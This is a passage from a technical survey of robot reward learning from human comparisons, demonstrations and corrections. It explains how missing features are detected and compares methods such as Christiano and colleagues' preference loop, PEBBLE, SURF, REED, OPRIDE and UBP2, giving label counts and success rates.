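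A careless teacher can produce the same signal even when the list contains the right feature. Suppose the person does care about the laptop but isn't paying attention, and demonstrates three different routes: high around the laptop, low across it and high across it. Every row again fits best with β = 0.1, which now has a probability of 74%.

The two people differ in consistency. The first took the same route three times, which someone choosing at random would do only one time in 16. A low β with repeatable behaviour suggests a missing feature, while a low β with scattered behaviour suggests carelessness or difficulty with the controls. To tell these apart, it is worth asking for two or three demonstrations of the same task from the same starting point.

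Bobu and colleagues tested the method with 12 people who guided a robot arm from a shelf to a table. The feature list contained efficiency, distance to the table and distance to the laptop. When the researchers asked people to avoid the laptop, the method inferred the correct weights with high confidence from ten of the 12 demonstrations. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their body, which wasn't on the list, the method used all 12 demonstrations together and assigned most of the probability to the lowest values of β.

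Two further tests exposed weaknesses. In one, the routes began from a different position, and some that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop. The program then inferred with high confidence that these people cared about the laptop. It didn't detect that a feature for distance from the body was missing, because the laptop feature explained the routes well. Varying the positions of the person and the laptop would separate the two explanations, as would more demonstrations that happen to pass close to the laptop.

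The second weakness was a false alarm. The table feature added up the cup's height over the whole movement, so the ideal route dropped to the table immediately and stayed there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which seemed more natural to them, and the program treated this as noise. One demonstration wasn't enough to clearly identify the right feature, but all 12 together were. Even consistent behaviour could have misled a designer, because people moved the cup in similar ways that didn't match the formula. The designer would have needed to change how the feature measures height, not add a new one.

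With a longer feature list, some combination of weights is more likely to explain any single human input, even if the explanation is wrong. Bobu and colleagues warn that detecting a gap in the list then takes much more input, enough that no single set of weights can explain all of it.

### The same test for a push

During a correction, the robot has no time to compare every possible set of weights. Bobu and colleagues instead ask how much effort the person wasted. The program works out which listed features the push changed, then finds the gentlest push that would have changed them by the same amount. The estimate is

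β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where u is the actual push, u* is the gentlest equivalent, k is the number of joints and λ is how much people mind the effort. Take seven joints, λ = 1 and a push of strength 5. If the gentlest equivalent has strength 4.9, β is about 3.5. If it has strength 1, most of the push did nothing for the listed features, and β falls to 0.15. The person was probably trying to change something else, such as the angle of the cup.

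In recordings of 12 people who each corrected a robot on purpose, β was significantly higher when the robot's list included the feature they were correcting. The researchers used these recordings to learn what values to expect in each case, since the formula alone doesn't give a cutoff for when β is too low. A designer would need a similar set of labelled examples for a new robot.

Another 12 people then corrected the robot by pushing it while it learned. The program made a smaller update whenever the listed features seemed to explain a push poorly. On tasks where the list lacked the relevant feature, this lowered regret compared with a learner that gave every push full weight. On tasks where the list was adequate, the two did not differ significantly. The method limits the damage from a missing feature, but the robot still doesn't learn what the person wanted.

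### Features that people neglected

Adding features won't help when a listed feature looks unimportant only because people neglected it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) developed the statistical test behind the three-way sorting of features described earlier in *Robots That Know What to Ask*. The test relies on people holding a feature steady when they are trying to control it. If someone keeps a cup within a few degrees of upright in every demonstration but passes anywhere from 10 to 40 cm from the laptop, they are controlling the angle and not the distance.

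How much variation counts as high depends on the feature and the task, so the researchers simulate robots that do and don't account for each feature, and compare the variation in the person's demonstrations with that of both groups. High variation can mean that the person doesn't care about the feature or that they neglected it while demonstrating. The demonstrations can't distinguish these explanations, so the robot names the feature it is unsure about and requests more demonstrations with that feature in mind.

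In their later work, Merker and colleagues found that people who answered comparisons rated the physical demand at 3.8 out of 100, while a separate group who gave corrective demonstrations rated it at 31.7. Overall workload didn't differ significantly.

The same statistic could help screen features that the designer left off the list. For example, if the distance to the person's body barely changes across demonstrations while the listed features vary, that distance is a good candidate to add. The objects have to move between demonstrations, though, or the distance may stay constant because nothing in the scene changed.

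### Naming what is missing

When a test suggests that a feature is missing, somebody has to work out which one to add. A simple way is to run the robot with its learned reward and compare its route with the person's. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) automates this. A language model receives the demonstration and the robot's best route, suggests one feature that explains the difference and writes code to compute it. The program refits the weights and repeats the process until the two routes are close enough.

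They compared this method with a reward learned on the full state of 97 numbers, for a simulated arm carrying a coffee mug. The scores below run from 0 for the worst possible route to 1 for the best. Each is an average over four preferences, tested with goal positions that the demonstrations hadn't covered.

| Input to the reward | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Features added one at a time after comparing routes | 0.74 |
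| Features that a language model listed all at once | 0.54 |
| Full state | 0.38 |
| None (random routes) | 0.38 |

With so few demonstrations, learning from the full state was no better than choosing a route at random. This is strong evidence for a short, well-chosen list on this task. But the program stopped based on a comparison of routes on the true features, which a real robot wouldn't have access to. A person would have to judge whether the new route was good enough, which Peng and colleagues didn't test.

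*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) points out that a feature list can also contain irrelevant features or describe a relevant one too narrowly, so adding features isn't always the right repair. Someone who tells the robot to keep coffee away from a laptop probably wants it kept away from a phone as well. In the paper's method, FLEX, a language model first checks whether the current list covers a person's spoken or typed correction, and adds a feature if it doesn't. The model then broadens features that are too specific and removes irrelevant ones.

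In a simulated grid where the list needed all three kinds of repair, FLEX scored 0.99 on the same scale. The earlier method of Peng and colleagues, which only adds features, scored 0.69, and a method that starts from an exhaustive list and deletes features scored 0.83. On simulated arm tasks with five corrections in a row, FLEX's score stayed high while the other methods' scores fell, partly because those methods accumulated irrelevant features. Twelve people who typed their own corrections rated FLEX significantly higher than the add-only method for task performance and understanding what they meant.

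Writing one sentence takes a person far less effort than answering a new set of comparisons, so asking for one is a sensible step as soon as the robot does something unexpected. However, the researchers told the participants which preferences to teach, and all of them were common-sense ones, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. The researchers acknowledge that the method breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences. If someone wants the mug kept away from a wooden bowl for reasons of their own, the language model may well delete the bowl from the list. Asking the person to compare pairs that tie on the listed features avoids this weakness, because it relies on the person's own answers and doesn't assume anything about what people usually want.

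## Training a reward network on the raw state

A designer who keeps finding gaps in the feature list, or who can't write one at all, can train a reward network on the raw state instead. Most later systems that do this with comparisons use the training loop from Christiano and colleagues (2017), with some parts changed.

### The training loop

The system contains a policy network, which chooses actions, and a reward network, which scores them. Three processes run at the same time:

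1. The policy acts in the environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more of the predicted reward.
2. A program cuts pairs of short clips from the policy's recent behaviour and sends them to a person.
3. Another program adjusts the reward network to fit the person's answers.

The person picks a clip, declares a tie or clicks "can't tell", in which case the program discards the pair. To fit the rest, Christiano and colleagues minimise the *cross-entropy loss*:

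loss = −Σ [μ_A · ln P(A preferred to B) + μ_B · ln P(B preferred to A)]

Here μ_A is 1 if the person picked clip A, 0 if they picked B and 0.5 for a tie, and μ_B is 1 − μ_A. P is the Bradley-Terry probability computed from the network's scores. If the network gives A an 82% chance and the person picks A, the pair adds 0.20 to the loss. If the person picks B, it adds 1.70, and training shifts the network's parameters to raise B's score relative to A's. The allowance for random answers described earlier keeps P at 5% or more, so one careless click can add at most 3.0.

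"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" trains three reward networks, each on its own random sample of the comparisons, and averages their normalised scores. Each network also has a set of held-out comparisons. If a network fits its training comparisons much better than the held-out ones, it is probably memorising the training set, so the program increases a penalty on large parameters.

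The three networks also help choose the questions. The program gathers ten times as many pairs as it will show, has each network predict the answer, and keeps the pairs on which the predictions vary most. If the networks predict 10%, 50% and 90% for a pair, the answer helps to decide which network is right, which it wouldn't if all three predicted 50%.

In the robotics tasks, a quarter of the comparisons used behavior from an untrained policy that moved at random. After that, the program requested comparisons less often as training went on.

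Christiano and colleagues also removed other clues about the task. In the standard versions of some robotics tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls over, so a learner can infer that falling matters. They replaced this rule with a penalty that the network had to learn from the comparisons. They also covered the score in the Atari games and dropped the usual penalty on large motor torques, because torques aren't visible in a video.

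### 700, 5,500 and 900 comparisons

With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched training on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks, which ranged from balancing a pendulum to walking on four legs. With 1,400 comparisons from a simulated teacher, it did slightly better than training on the true reward. The researchers suggest the learned reward was easier to learn from because it gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before success.

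Results varied across the seven Atari games. In BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 simulated comparisons were enough to match or come close to training on the real score. Training got near that level more slowly in Seaquest and Qbert, and never reached it in Space Invaders and Breakout. People gave 5,500 answers per game. In Qbert, the policy trained on those answers couldn't finish the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The reward network kept only the latest 3,000 labels, so by the end it no longer used many of the human answers.

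The researchers then taught behaviours for which no reward existed, making the comparisons themselves. A one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, and a two-legged one learned to run on one leg from 800. In the driving game Enduro, about 1,300 comparisons taught the car to stay level with other cars. These counts were enough for people who knew the system well, but they aren't minimums, and the only test of success was watching the result.

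### Changing one part at a time

To find out which parts of their method mattered, Christiano and colleagues repeated the experiments with a simulated teacher, using 700 labels per robotics task and about 5,500 per game. They tried choosing questions at random, using a single reward network, asking questions only at the start of training, removing the parameter penalty, using single frames instead of clips (for the robots only), and asking for numerical scores instead of comparisons.

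Collecting all the human labels at the start of training worked badly because of the distribution shift described earlier. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. A team that trains a reward network on the raw state has to keep people available throughout training, or start from clips that already cover good and bad behaviour.

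Single frames needed far more comparisons than clips to achieve the same results. For the robots, comparisons also worked much better than exact numerical scores, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much that the scores were hard to fit. In the Atari games, neither method was consistently better.

Asking about the pairs on which the networks disagreed helped less than one might expect, and in some tasks it worked worse than asking about random pairs. One likely reason is that three networks are a crude sample of all the rewards that fit the answers, whereas a feature-based learner's 1,000 sets of weights cover the possible weightings of four features quite well.

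### What a feature list might have saved

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler learner would have been enough for the robotics tasks. Most of the true rewards were linear in distances, positions and velocities. The instructions to contractors were almost lists of features. For the one-legged Hopper, contractors had to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and to break ties by its height.

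The researchers didn't test a feature-based learner on these robots, so the number of comparisons it would need can only be inferred. With two features, such as forward speed and height, only the ratio of the weights is unknown. Estimating that ratio to within 5% of its range takes at least 4.3 bits, or five error-free answers. In the driving and ball-tossing studies, real people needed five to eight times the theoretical minimum. At that rate, a feature-based learner would need 22 to 35 comparisons here, compared with 700 for the network.

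Most of that saving comes from knowing which quantities matter rather than from the reward's simple form. Suppose a robot's state has 11 readings and the designer knows only that the reward is quadratic. There are 77 possible terms (the readings, their squares and their products), and estimating all the weights to within 5% takes at least 330 answers. If the designer also knows that only three terms matter, but not which three, the minimum falls to 25 answers. In practice, the same multiple of five to eight raises that to between 125 and 200.

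The backflip is harder to describe with a list of features. A designer might choose backward rotation and height, but would have to train the robot to find out whether it also lands on its foot.

### Networks trained on demonstrations

Demonstrations can train a reward network too. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked with maps divided into cells. As in the model of demonstrations described earlier, a route is exponentially more likely the higher its total reward. Training repeats four steps:

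1. The network gives every cell a reward.
2. A planner works out how often someone who followed that reward would visit each cell.
3. The program subtracts these expected visits from the demonstrator's actual visits.
4. It uses the differences to adjust the network, raising the reward of cells that the demonstrator visited more often than expected and lowering the others.

If the demonstrator crosses a cell in 60% of routes and the planner predicts 20%, the difference of 0.4 raises that cell's reward. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the same rule uses the difference between the demonstrator's feature totals and the planner's.

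The first test map had 32 by 32 cells and scattered coloured objects. A cell was good if it was near objects of two particular colours, bad if it was near only the first of them, and neutral otherwise. All the learners received the distance to the nearest object of each colour. A weighted sum of these distances couldn't express the rule. A Gaussian process learned it from few demonstrations, and the network needed more to do as well.

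On a second map, every cell was red or blue. The reward depended on whether exactly four or exactly five of the nine cells in a neighbourhood were blue. On this map the network did better than the Gaussian process, which did poorly on colour patterns that weren't in its training data.

Wulfmeier and colleagues then replaced the features with only the contents of each cell, so the network had to learn distances and neighbourhoods. It needed more demonstrations, but its performance approached that of the version with well-designed features. This is encouraging, although the demonstrators were simulated and the maps were much smaller than a camera image. Bobu and colleagues later compared this method with separately taught features on a robot arm.

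The second step is impossible on a real arm, because nobody has an exact model of how the arm and the objects will respond. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) replaced the planner with the robot's own attempts. Random attempts would be little use because nearly all of them would be bad. So the program trains a policy on the current reward, records what the robot does, refits the reward so that the demonstrations score better than these attempts, and repeats. The attempts get closer to the demonstrations each round, which makes the comparison more demanding.

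They tested this on a PR2, a two-armed robot. People gave 25 to 30 demonstrations per task by guiding the arm, which takes about ten minutes at 20 seconds each.

| Task | Reward | Robot attempts during learning | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Placing a dish in a rack | network | 90 | 100% |
| Pouring almonds into a cup | network | 75 and 130, for two cup positions | 85% |
| Pouring almonds into a cup | quadratic function of the same inputs | 120 | 0% |

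The demonstrations were enough partly because people had already done much of the work of finding features. For the dish, the network's inputs were the gripper's pose and velocity relative to the target slot. For pouring, a separate network had compressed the camera images into a few points without using labels. Finn and colleagues also added penalties to favour rewards that changed smoothly and rose steadily during each demonstration. When they tried to learn directly from the pixels, the method failed because the problem was too underdetermined.

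The 0% in the last row is weak evidence against feature-based rewards, because it shows only that simple combinations of the raw inputs couldn't express pouring. A designer would have written a more specific feature, such as the cup's tilt when it is away from the target.

The pouring reward learned from a few dozen demonstrations also didn't transfer well. When the researchers used the finished reward to train a new policy, that policy succeeded in 34% of attempts. The 85% success rate came from policies trained while the reward was still adapting to the new cup position.

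### Why a network needs more labels

Many reward functions fit the same answers. A comparison depends only on the total score of each clip, so it doesn't determine how the total is divided between steps. Suppose a person prefers a three-step clip in which the arm goes round the laptop. One network might score the steps 1, 1 and 1, and another 0, 0 and 3. Both predict the answer equally well, but the second gives the policy no credit for the first two steps. In a feature-based reward, the step scores follow from the feature values, and the same weights apply to every step of every clip. The program therefore can't shift credit from one step to another without changing its predictions for other clips.

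In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) measured how much this ambiguity matters on ten simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. They trained networks on comparisons of 64-step clips, then used them to train policies in two ways, rewarding each step with either its own score or its clip's total.

| Comparisons | Success using single-step scores | Success using clip totals |
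| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 40% | 51% |
| 500 | 67% | 78% |

The training labels were the same in both columns, so the totals must have been more reliable than the step scores. The size of the gap depends on the data. The clips came from four policies of different skill, so the steps within a clip tended to be about equally good. Taranovic and colleagues expect single-step scores to do better when clips mix good and bad actions. Their networks learned an *advantage* (how much better an action is than the policy's usual choice) instead of a reward, but an advantage has the same problem.

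Correlated inputs cause a similar difficulty. When a robot arm presses a button, the gripper approaches the button, the elbow straightens and the button moves at about the same time. A reward network can fit the person's answers using any of these changes or a mixture of them. To learn which ones matter, it needs clips in which they don't occur together, such as one where the elbow is straight but the gripper is in the wrong place. A designer who specifies only the button's position and the gripper's distance from it as features rules out the elbow before collecting any answers.

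Images make this worse. Finn and colleagues point out that images from demonstrations can look very different from images of the robot's own attempts, particularly when a person guides the arm. If the person's hand is visible in every demonstration and in none of the attempts, a network could presumably fit the data by rewarding images that show a hand.

Irrelevant inputs increase the number of labels needed even when they aren't strongly correlated with the reward. When Wulfmeier and colleagues added colours that had no effect on the reward, their network overfitted slightly more than the Gaussian process did. The effect is likely to be larger with thousands of pixels than with a handful of colours.

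### PEBBLE

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, kept the training loop but changed how the policy learns, so that each label has more effect.

An untrained robot mostly twitches, and people can't learn much from comparing clips of twitching. In PEBBLE, the robot therefore explores before anyone compares any clips. For 10,000 steps it receives a reward for reaching states far from those it has already visited, so the first clips show a variety of movements.

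PEBBLE's other change is to keep all its experience and rescore every step each time the reward network changes. Christiano and colleagues used reinforcement learning algorithms that learn only from recent behaviour, because scores from an outdated reward would mislead the policy. In tests on a four-legged robot, rescoring improved performance considerably, and exploring first improved it further.

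With 1,400 simulated comparisons per task, PEBBLE matched training on the true reward in three locomotion tasks. An updated version of the older method fell short of its own results with the true reward, even with up to 2,100 comparisons. PEBBLE also matched training on the true reward in six Meta-World tasks, but with much larger budgets. The budget was 2,500 to 10,000 comparisons for closing a drawer, pressing a button, and opening a window or a door, and 25,000 or 50,000 for opening a drawer and sweeping an object into a hole.

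Their experiments with human answers used far fewer labels, which the researchers provided themselves. They used 50 comparisons to teach a robot to swing a pole, 200 to teach a four-legged robot to wave a leg, and 50 to teach the one-legged Hopper to do a backflip. Christiano and colleagues had used 900 for the backflip, but neither group measured the quality of the flips on a common scale, so the 18-fold reduction is only a rough guide to the improvement.

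In one task, human comparisons corrected a flaw in the benchmark's hand-written reward, which had let a two-legged walker get the maximum score while using only one leg. After training with 200 comparisons, the walker used both legs.

### Counts from 2017 to 2026

PEBBLE became the usual baseline, partly through the B-Pref benchmark. Lee and colleagues based B-Pref on the simulator's readings instead of images, because images would add the separate problem of learning a representation. Most label counts published since then therefore leave out that problem, which is the hardest part of learning from a camera.

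Later studies often give PEBBLE far fewer comparisons, and it does much worse. *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested it on six Meta-World tasks with 250 or 1,000 comparisons. After a million training steps, PEBBLE's average success rate was 53%, while the best of four other existing methods reached 70%. On the window-opening task, PEBBLE had matched training on the true reward in 2021 when allowed thousands of comparisons, but with 250 it succeeded 20% of the time.

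In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) tested PEBBLE with fewer comparisons than the usual schedule provides, which is 50 every 5,000 steps, or 5,000 over a full run. PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60% with 5 comparisons every 5,000 steps (500 in total) and with 50 every 20,000 steps (1,250 in total). It also performed poorly on the window task when trained on 400 answers from five volunteers.

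Other budgets vary with the task. *On The Sample Complexity Bounds In Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives PEBBLE 100 labels for a walking robot and 1,000 for opening a door. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) uses 2,000 comparisons for each of three pushing and placing tasks. *PB²* (2025) uses only 4 to 20 for simple navigation problems.

Offline methods learn from stored behaviour, with all the human comparisons collected in advance. In tests by Taranovic and colleagues, P-IQL, a standard offline method, succeeded 49% of the time with 50 comparisons, barely better than plain imitation at 46%. With 500 comparisons, P-IQL reached 71% and imitation 57%. The stored behaviour included some fairly skilled attempts, which a robot that starts from nothing doesn't have. When ten people each answered 50 questions per task, P-IQL succeeded in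 64% of attempts on the door-opening task, compared with 74% for imitation, so 50 comparisons were too few for the learned reward to help on that task.

| Task | Input | Teacher | Labels per task | Result | Work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eight simulated robots | simulator readings | people | 700 comparisons | close to the true reward | Christiano and colleagues |
| Seven Atari games | images | people | 5,500 comparisons | mixed | Christiano and colleagues |
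| Backflip | simulator readings | researchers | 900 comparisons | consistent backflips | Christiano and colleagues |
| Placing a dish, pouring (real robot) | gripper readings, plus image features for pouring | people | 25–30 demonstrations | 100% and 85% success | Finn and colleagues |
| Three locomotion tasks | simulator readings | simulated | 1,400 comparisons | matched the true reward | Lee and colleagues (PEBBLE) |
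| Six manipulation tasks | simulator readings | simulated | budgets of 2,500–50,000 comparisons | matched the true reward | Lee and colleagues (PEBBLE) |
| Backflip | simulator readings | researchers | 50 comparisons | backflip | Lee and colleagues (PEBBLE) |
| Six manipulation tasks | simulator readings | simulated | 250 or 1,000 comparisons | 53% success (PEBBLE) | Ni and colleagues |
| Opening a window | simulator readings | people | 400 comparisons | PEBBLE struggled | Cao and colleagues |
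| Ten manipulation tasks, stored behaviour | simulator readings | simulated | 50 comparisons | 49% success (P-IQL) | Taranovic and colleagues |
| Ten manipulation tasks, stored behaviour | simulator readings | simulated | 500 comparisons | 71% success (P-IQL) | Taranovic and colleagues |
| Pressing a button, opening a door, stored behaviour | simulator readings | people | 50 comparisons | 53% and 64% success (P-IQL) | Taranovic and colleagues |

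The experiments in these rows differ in clip length as well as number of labels. Each clip lasted 10 time steps in the 2021 manipulation experiments. Ni and colleagues used 50 steps, so their teacher judged five times as much behaviour per label. A real person would probably take longer to label the longer clips.

The teacher in the simulated rows also never makes a mistake. Cao and colleagues tested MRN, a successor to PEBBLE, on the button task with a teacher who sometimes did. When the teacher got 10% of its answers wrong, the robot pressed the button in 16% of attempts. With 15% of answers wrong, it almost never did.

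For a manipulation task with simulator-style readings, 500 to 5,000 comparisons is a reasonable first target. At about 4 seconds per answer, a person would need one to eleven hours, after doubling the time to allow for the simulated teachers. For a four-feature driving reward, 70 answers were enough. Those would take under an hour even at 44 seconds each, though someone would first have to write the features.

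## Reducing the labels a reward network needs

For a manipulation task, a reward network may need 500 to 5,000 comparisons to learn which aspects of the raw state matter and how much the person cares about each. Only the person knows how much they care, but the network can learn much of what matters from other sources, such as unlabelled behaviour, labels for other tasks, or other people's labels. A program can also reduce the number of labels needed by using more computation to choose its questions.

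Most of the methods below extend PEBBLE or compete with it. Most of the experiments use a simulated teacher that never makes a mistake, so their label counts need to be doubled, as before.

### Predicting what follows an action

A robot in training stores every step it takes, but PEBBLE's reward network learns only from the clips that someone has compared. Fifty comparisons of two 50-step clips cover at most 5,000 steps, out of perhaps half a million. In 2023, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, found a use for the rest. Their method, REED, has four steps:

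1. The network turns the current state and the chosen action into a list of numbers, z.
2. A simple extra layer uses z to predict how the network will encode the next state.
3. The program compares this prediction with the encoding of the state that actually followed, and adjusts the network to bring them closer.
4. A linear layer on top of z gives the reward, and the person's comparisons train it in the usual way.

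The first three steps need no labels. The program repeats them on all its stored experience before each new set of questions. Actions with similar outcomes should then get similar values of z, so an answer about one is also evidence about the others.

In the third step, the network can make perfect predictions by encoding every state identically, but z is then useless. The *contrastive* version of REED prevents this by making the network pick out the true next state from a set of other states. The *distillation* version only requires the prediction and the encoding to match, and it often collapsed in this way on the Meta-World robot-arm tasks, where observations look very similar.

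Metcalf and colleagues report that REED with 50 comparisons performs as well as existing methods with 500. Their scores on three simulated walking and running tasks support this less clearly. Each score is the policy's return as a share of the return with the true reward, averaged over training and ten runs.

| Task | PEBBLE, 50 comparisons | Better version of REED, 50 | PEBBLE, 500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
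| Two-legged walker | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Four-legged walker | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Running cheetah | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.86 |

REED fully matched the older method only on the four-legged walker. On the other two tasks, it closed 85% and 69% of the gap. The table uses the better of the two versions for each task, but a designer couldn't know in advance which version that would be. With 50 comparisons on the four-legged walker, the contrastive version scored 0.31, slightly below PEBBLE.

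The gain was smaller on Meta-World. With 2,500 comparisons, the contrastive version of REED raised the score for pressing a button from 0.37 to 0.49, but PEBBLE reached 0.66 with 10,000. At 10,000 comparisons, REED made no difference on that task. Metcalf and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to a lack of variety in the stored behaviour, which leaves little to learn from predicting it.

They also tested whether any extra training task would help as much. For policies that worked from images, they trained the reward network to cope with altered images rather than to predict outcomes. With 50 comparisons on the two-legged walker, the score was 5.6% with this task and 5.5% without it. REED improved on PEBBLE in the same setting, so the benefit seems to come from learning how the environment responds.

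### Letting the network label its own clips

Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, use the stored behaviour more directly, by having the reward network answer some of the questions itself. This is called *pseudo-labelling*:

1. The program picks a pair of clips that nobody has compared, and the network predicts which one the person would prefer.
2. If the network is less than 99% sure (99.9% on some tasks), the program discards the pair.
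3. Otherwise it crops both clips to the same, slightly shorter length, starting each at a random point.
4. It trains the network on the cropped pair as if a person had given the predicted answer.

The program crops the pairs that people labelled too, so each human answer produces many slightly different training examples.

Training a network on its own confident guesses adds no new information about what the person wants, but in effect it makes the network consistent between overlapping pieces of the same behaviour. This rules out some of the many rewards that fit the human answers equally well. Under the Bradley-Terry model, being at least 99% sure which clip the person prefers means that the two clips' summed rewards differ by at least 4.6. Suppose they differ by 5, but the cropped versions differ by only 1. The network then gives the same clip only a 73% chance of being preferred after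 cropping. The pseudo-label sets that chance at 100%, so training pushes the 73% up.

Cropping assumes that the preferred clip is still better after losing a few steps. This is usually true for walking, but it can be false when the preference depends on one brief moment, such as a cup passing over the corner of a laptop at the end of a clip.

On the window-opening task, SURF matched training on the true reward with 400 comparisons. PEBBLE had needed 2,500 in its original tests, and with 400 it fell far behind. SURF matched true-reward training on four of the six Meta-World tasks that Park and colleagues tried. On the two-legged walker, pseudo-labelling and cropping each helped on their own, and the gain was largest with 50 or 100 comparisons. When SURF learned that task from camera images, 200 comparisons brought it close to true-reward training.

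Lowering the confidence threshold to 95%, a common value in image recognition, made the results worse, presumably because more wrong guesses passed the threshold. Adding random noise to the robot's readings, another way to expand the training data, also made the results worse.

All these results come from a teacher that always picked the clip with the higher true reward. When Metcalf and colleagues compared the methods across four of B-Pref's simulated teachers, including the stochastic and mistaken ones, PEBBLE averaged 0.53, SURF 0.54, and the contrastive version of REED 0.68. An error in the human answers probably spreads further in SURF, because the network learns the error and then repeats it in confident pseudo-labels. REED's extra training doesn't use preferences, so it can't spread errors this way.

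For a team with real people and few labels, REED therefore looks like the safer of the two, at least for walking and running.

### Asking about differences that affect the policy

Tests by Christiano and colleagues showed that choosing questions by how much several reward networks disagree works less well than one might expect. One reason is that the networks may disagree about behaviour that no good policy would choose, in which case a person's answer improves the reward estimate where it doesn't matter.

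Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, choose questions by their effect on the policy instead. They assume that the robot already has a store of unlabelled movements. For each question, the program does the following:

1. It trains two reward networks on the answers so far.
2. For each network, it trains a *value function*, which estimates the total future reward from any state.
3. It looks for the pair of clips, A and B, with the largest value of |(V₁(A) − V₂(A)) − (V₁(B) − V₂(B))|.
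4. It asks the person to compare those two clips.

Suppose the first value function gives clip A 10 and clip B 8, while the second gives them 5 and 3. The scores differ, but both functions put A ahead by 2, so the formula gives zero and the program doesn't ask for a label. If the second function had given A 5 and B 9, the formula would give 6. The functions would then rank the clips in opposite orders, and a label would show which function is closer to the truth.

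After the last question, the program scores all the stored movements with the average of the two rewards and trains a policy on them. At the 30% of steps where the value estimates vary most, it multiplies future reward by 0.7 instead of the usual 0.99. This makes the policy less likely to rely on a high reward that may be wrong.

Yang and colleagues tested every method on 24 Meta-World tasks, with ten comparisons per task from a simulated teacher. On a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance, OPRIDE averaged 61, the strongest rival 53, and a method based on disagreement between reward networks 33. To isolate the effect of the questions, they also ran OPRIDE with its third step changed to compare rewards instead of values. The score fell from 79 to 10 for inserting a peg and from 79 to 18 for sweeping, but barely changed for simple reaching.

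Ten comparisons is very few, but the stored data also contributed a great deal. Each task came with 1,000 movements. Of these, 50 came from a program written to do the task, with some noise added, and the other 950 came from the same program taking random actions 80% of the time. Algorithms that learn from stored data tend to keep the policy close to that data, so they can produce decent behaviour even when the reward is worthless.

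Yang and colleagues tested this by setting every reward to zero. On seven tasks, the resulting policies averaged 37, compared with 60 for OPRIDE.

| Task | Zero reward, no labels | OPRIDE, 10 comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pushing a puck | 58 | 59 |
| Pushing past a wall | 82 | 102 |
| Hammering | 38 | 50 |
| Sweeping | 29 | 79 |
| Pushing a coffee mug | 8 | 59 |

On the first task in the table, the ten answers added almost nothing. This test is worth running for any team with stored behaviour before it collects labels, because the test takes no human time and shows how much of the result could be due to the labels.

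More comparisons helped up to a point. The score for hammering rose from 50 with ten comparisons to 79 with 30, but only to 80 with 100. The score for taking apart a fitted part rose from 27 to 36 and then 38. The paper's theory suggests why such a plateau is likely. It bounds the policy's shortfall by a sum of terms, only one of which shrinks with more comparisons, while some others shrink with more stored movements. Once the comparison term is small, only more or better stored movements can help much.

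OPRIDE has to update its value functions before every question, with more training each time, so the person answering would spend part of the session waiting. A complete run took about an hour on one consumer graphics card. Yang and colleagues also had 15 people each answer 50 questions per game for five Atari games. OPRIDE beat the four other methods on all five, which suggests that its questions are still useful when people give the answers.

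### Starting without stored behaviour

A new robot has no store of movements to draw on. In that case, Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, spend computation on getting the robot to produce behaviour worth asking about. Their program learns a model of how the environment responds to actions. Before each action, it uses this model to imagine about 3,000 short action sequences, in six rounds of 512, and gives each a score:

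score = predicted reward + expected value afterwards + bonuses for uncertainty

Each sequence gets separate bonuses for uncertainty about the reward, the environment and the value. The robot takes the first action of the sequence with the highest predicted total plus bonuses, then plans again. Suppose sequence A has a predicted total of 5 and a bonus of 0.5, while B has a predicted total of 4.5 and a bonus of 2. The robot tries B, because its sum is 6.5 and A's is 5.5. If people dislike the result, B's predicted reward and uncertainty both fall, and the robot becomes less likely to choose it again.

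The program chooses its questions similarly, ranking pairs of clips from everything the robot has done and favouring those with a high predicted preference and high uncertainty. When it has used up its comparisons, it stops planning and an ordinary policy network takes over.

For each task, Nabail and colleagues gave all methods the same number of simulated comparisons, from 500 for closing a door to 10,000 for using a hammer. UBP2's success rate, averaged over training and ten Meta-World tasks, was 76%. The same planner without the uncertainty bonuses or UBP2's method of choosing comparisons had a rate of 63%, and two successors to PEBBLE had rates of 61% and 62%. Removing only the method of choosing comparisons lowered UBP2's rate to 69%, so about half the improvement over the plain planner depended on that method.

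UBP2 helped mostly on the harder tasks. It averaged 78% on opening a drawer, compared with 44% for the best rival. All four methods scored above 91% on closing a door, and both successors to PEBBLE did better than UBP2 on pressing a coffee machine's button. Hammering remained difficult, at 30% with 10,000 comparisons. These experiments compared the methods using the same number of labels, so they don't measure how many labels UBP2 would save at equal performance. In a smaller test on two tasks, UBP2 remained effective with far fewer labels.

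The number of steps the planner looks ahead needs careful tuning. Looking eleven steps ahead instead of seven lowered the success rate for sweeping from 36% to 15%, though it helped on some other tasks. Nabail and colleagues tuned this number for each task. With a simulated teacher, tuning takes only computing time, but with people, every trial run would need new answers.

The advantage also shrank when the robot worked from camera images. Nabail and colleagues passed these through DINOv2, a general image network pretrained without task labels. On the two-legged walker, the version without uncertainty bonuses did as well as UBP2, and on the running cheetah, a method that doesn't plan beat both. A general image network evidently doesn't make the environment easy to model, and an inaccurate model leads to worse plans.

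### Borrowing from other tasks

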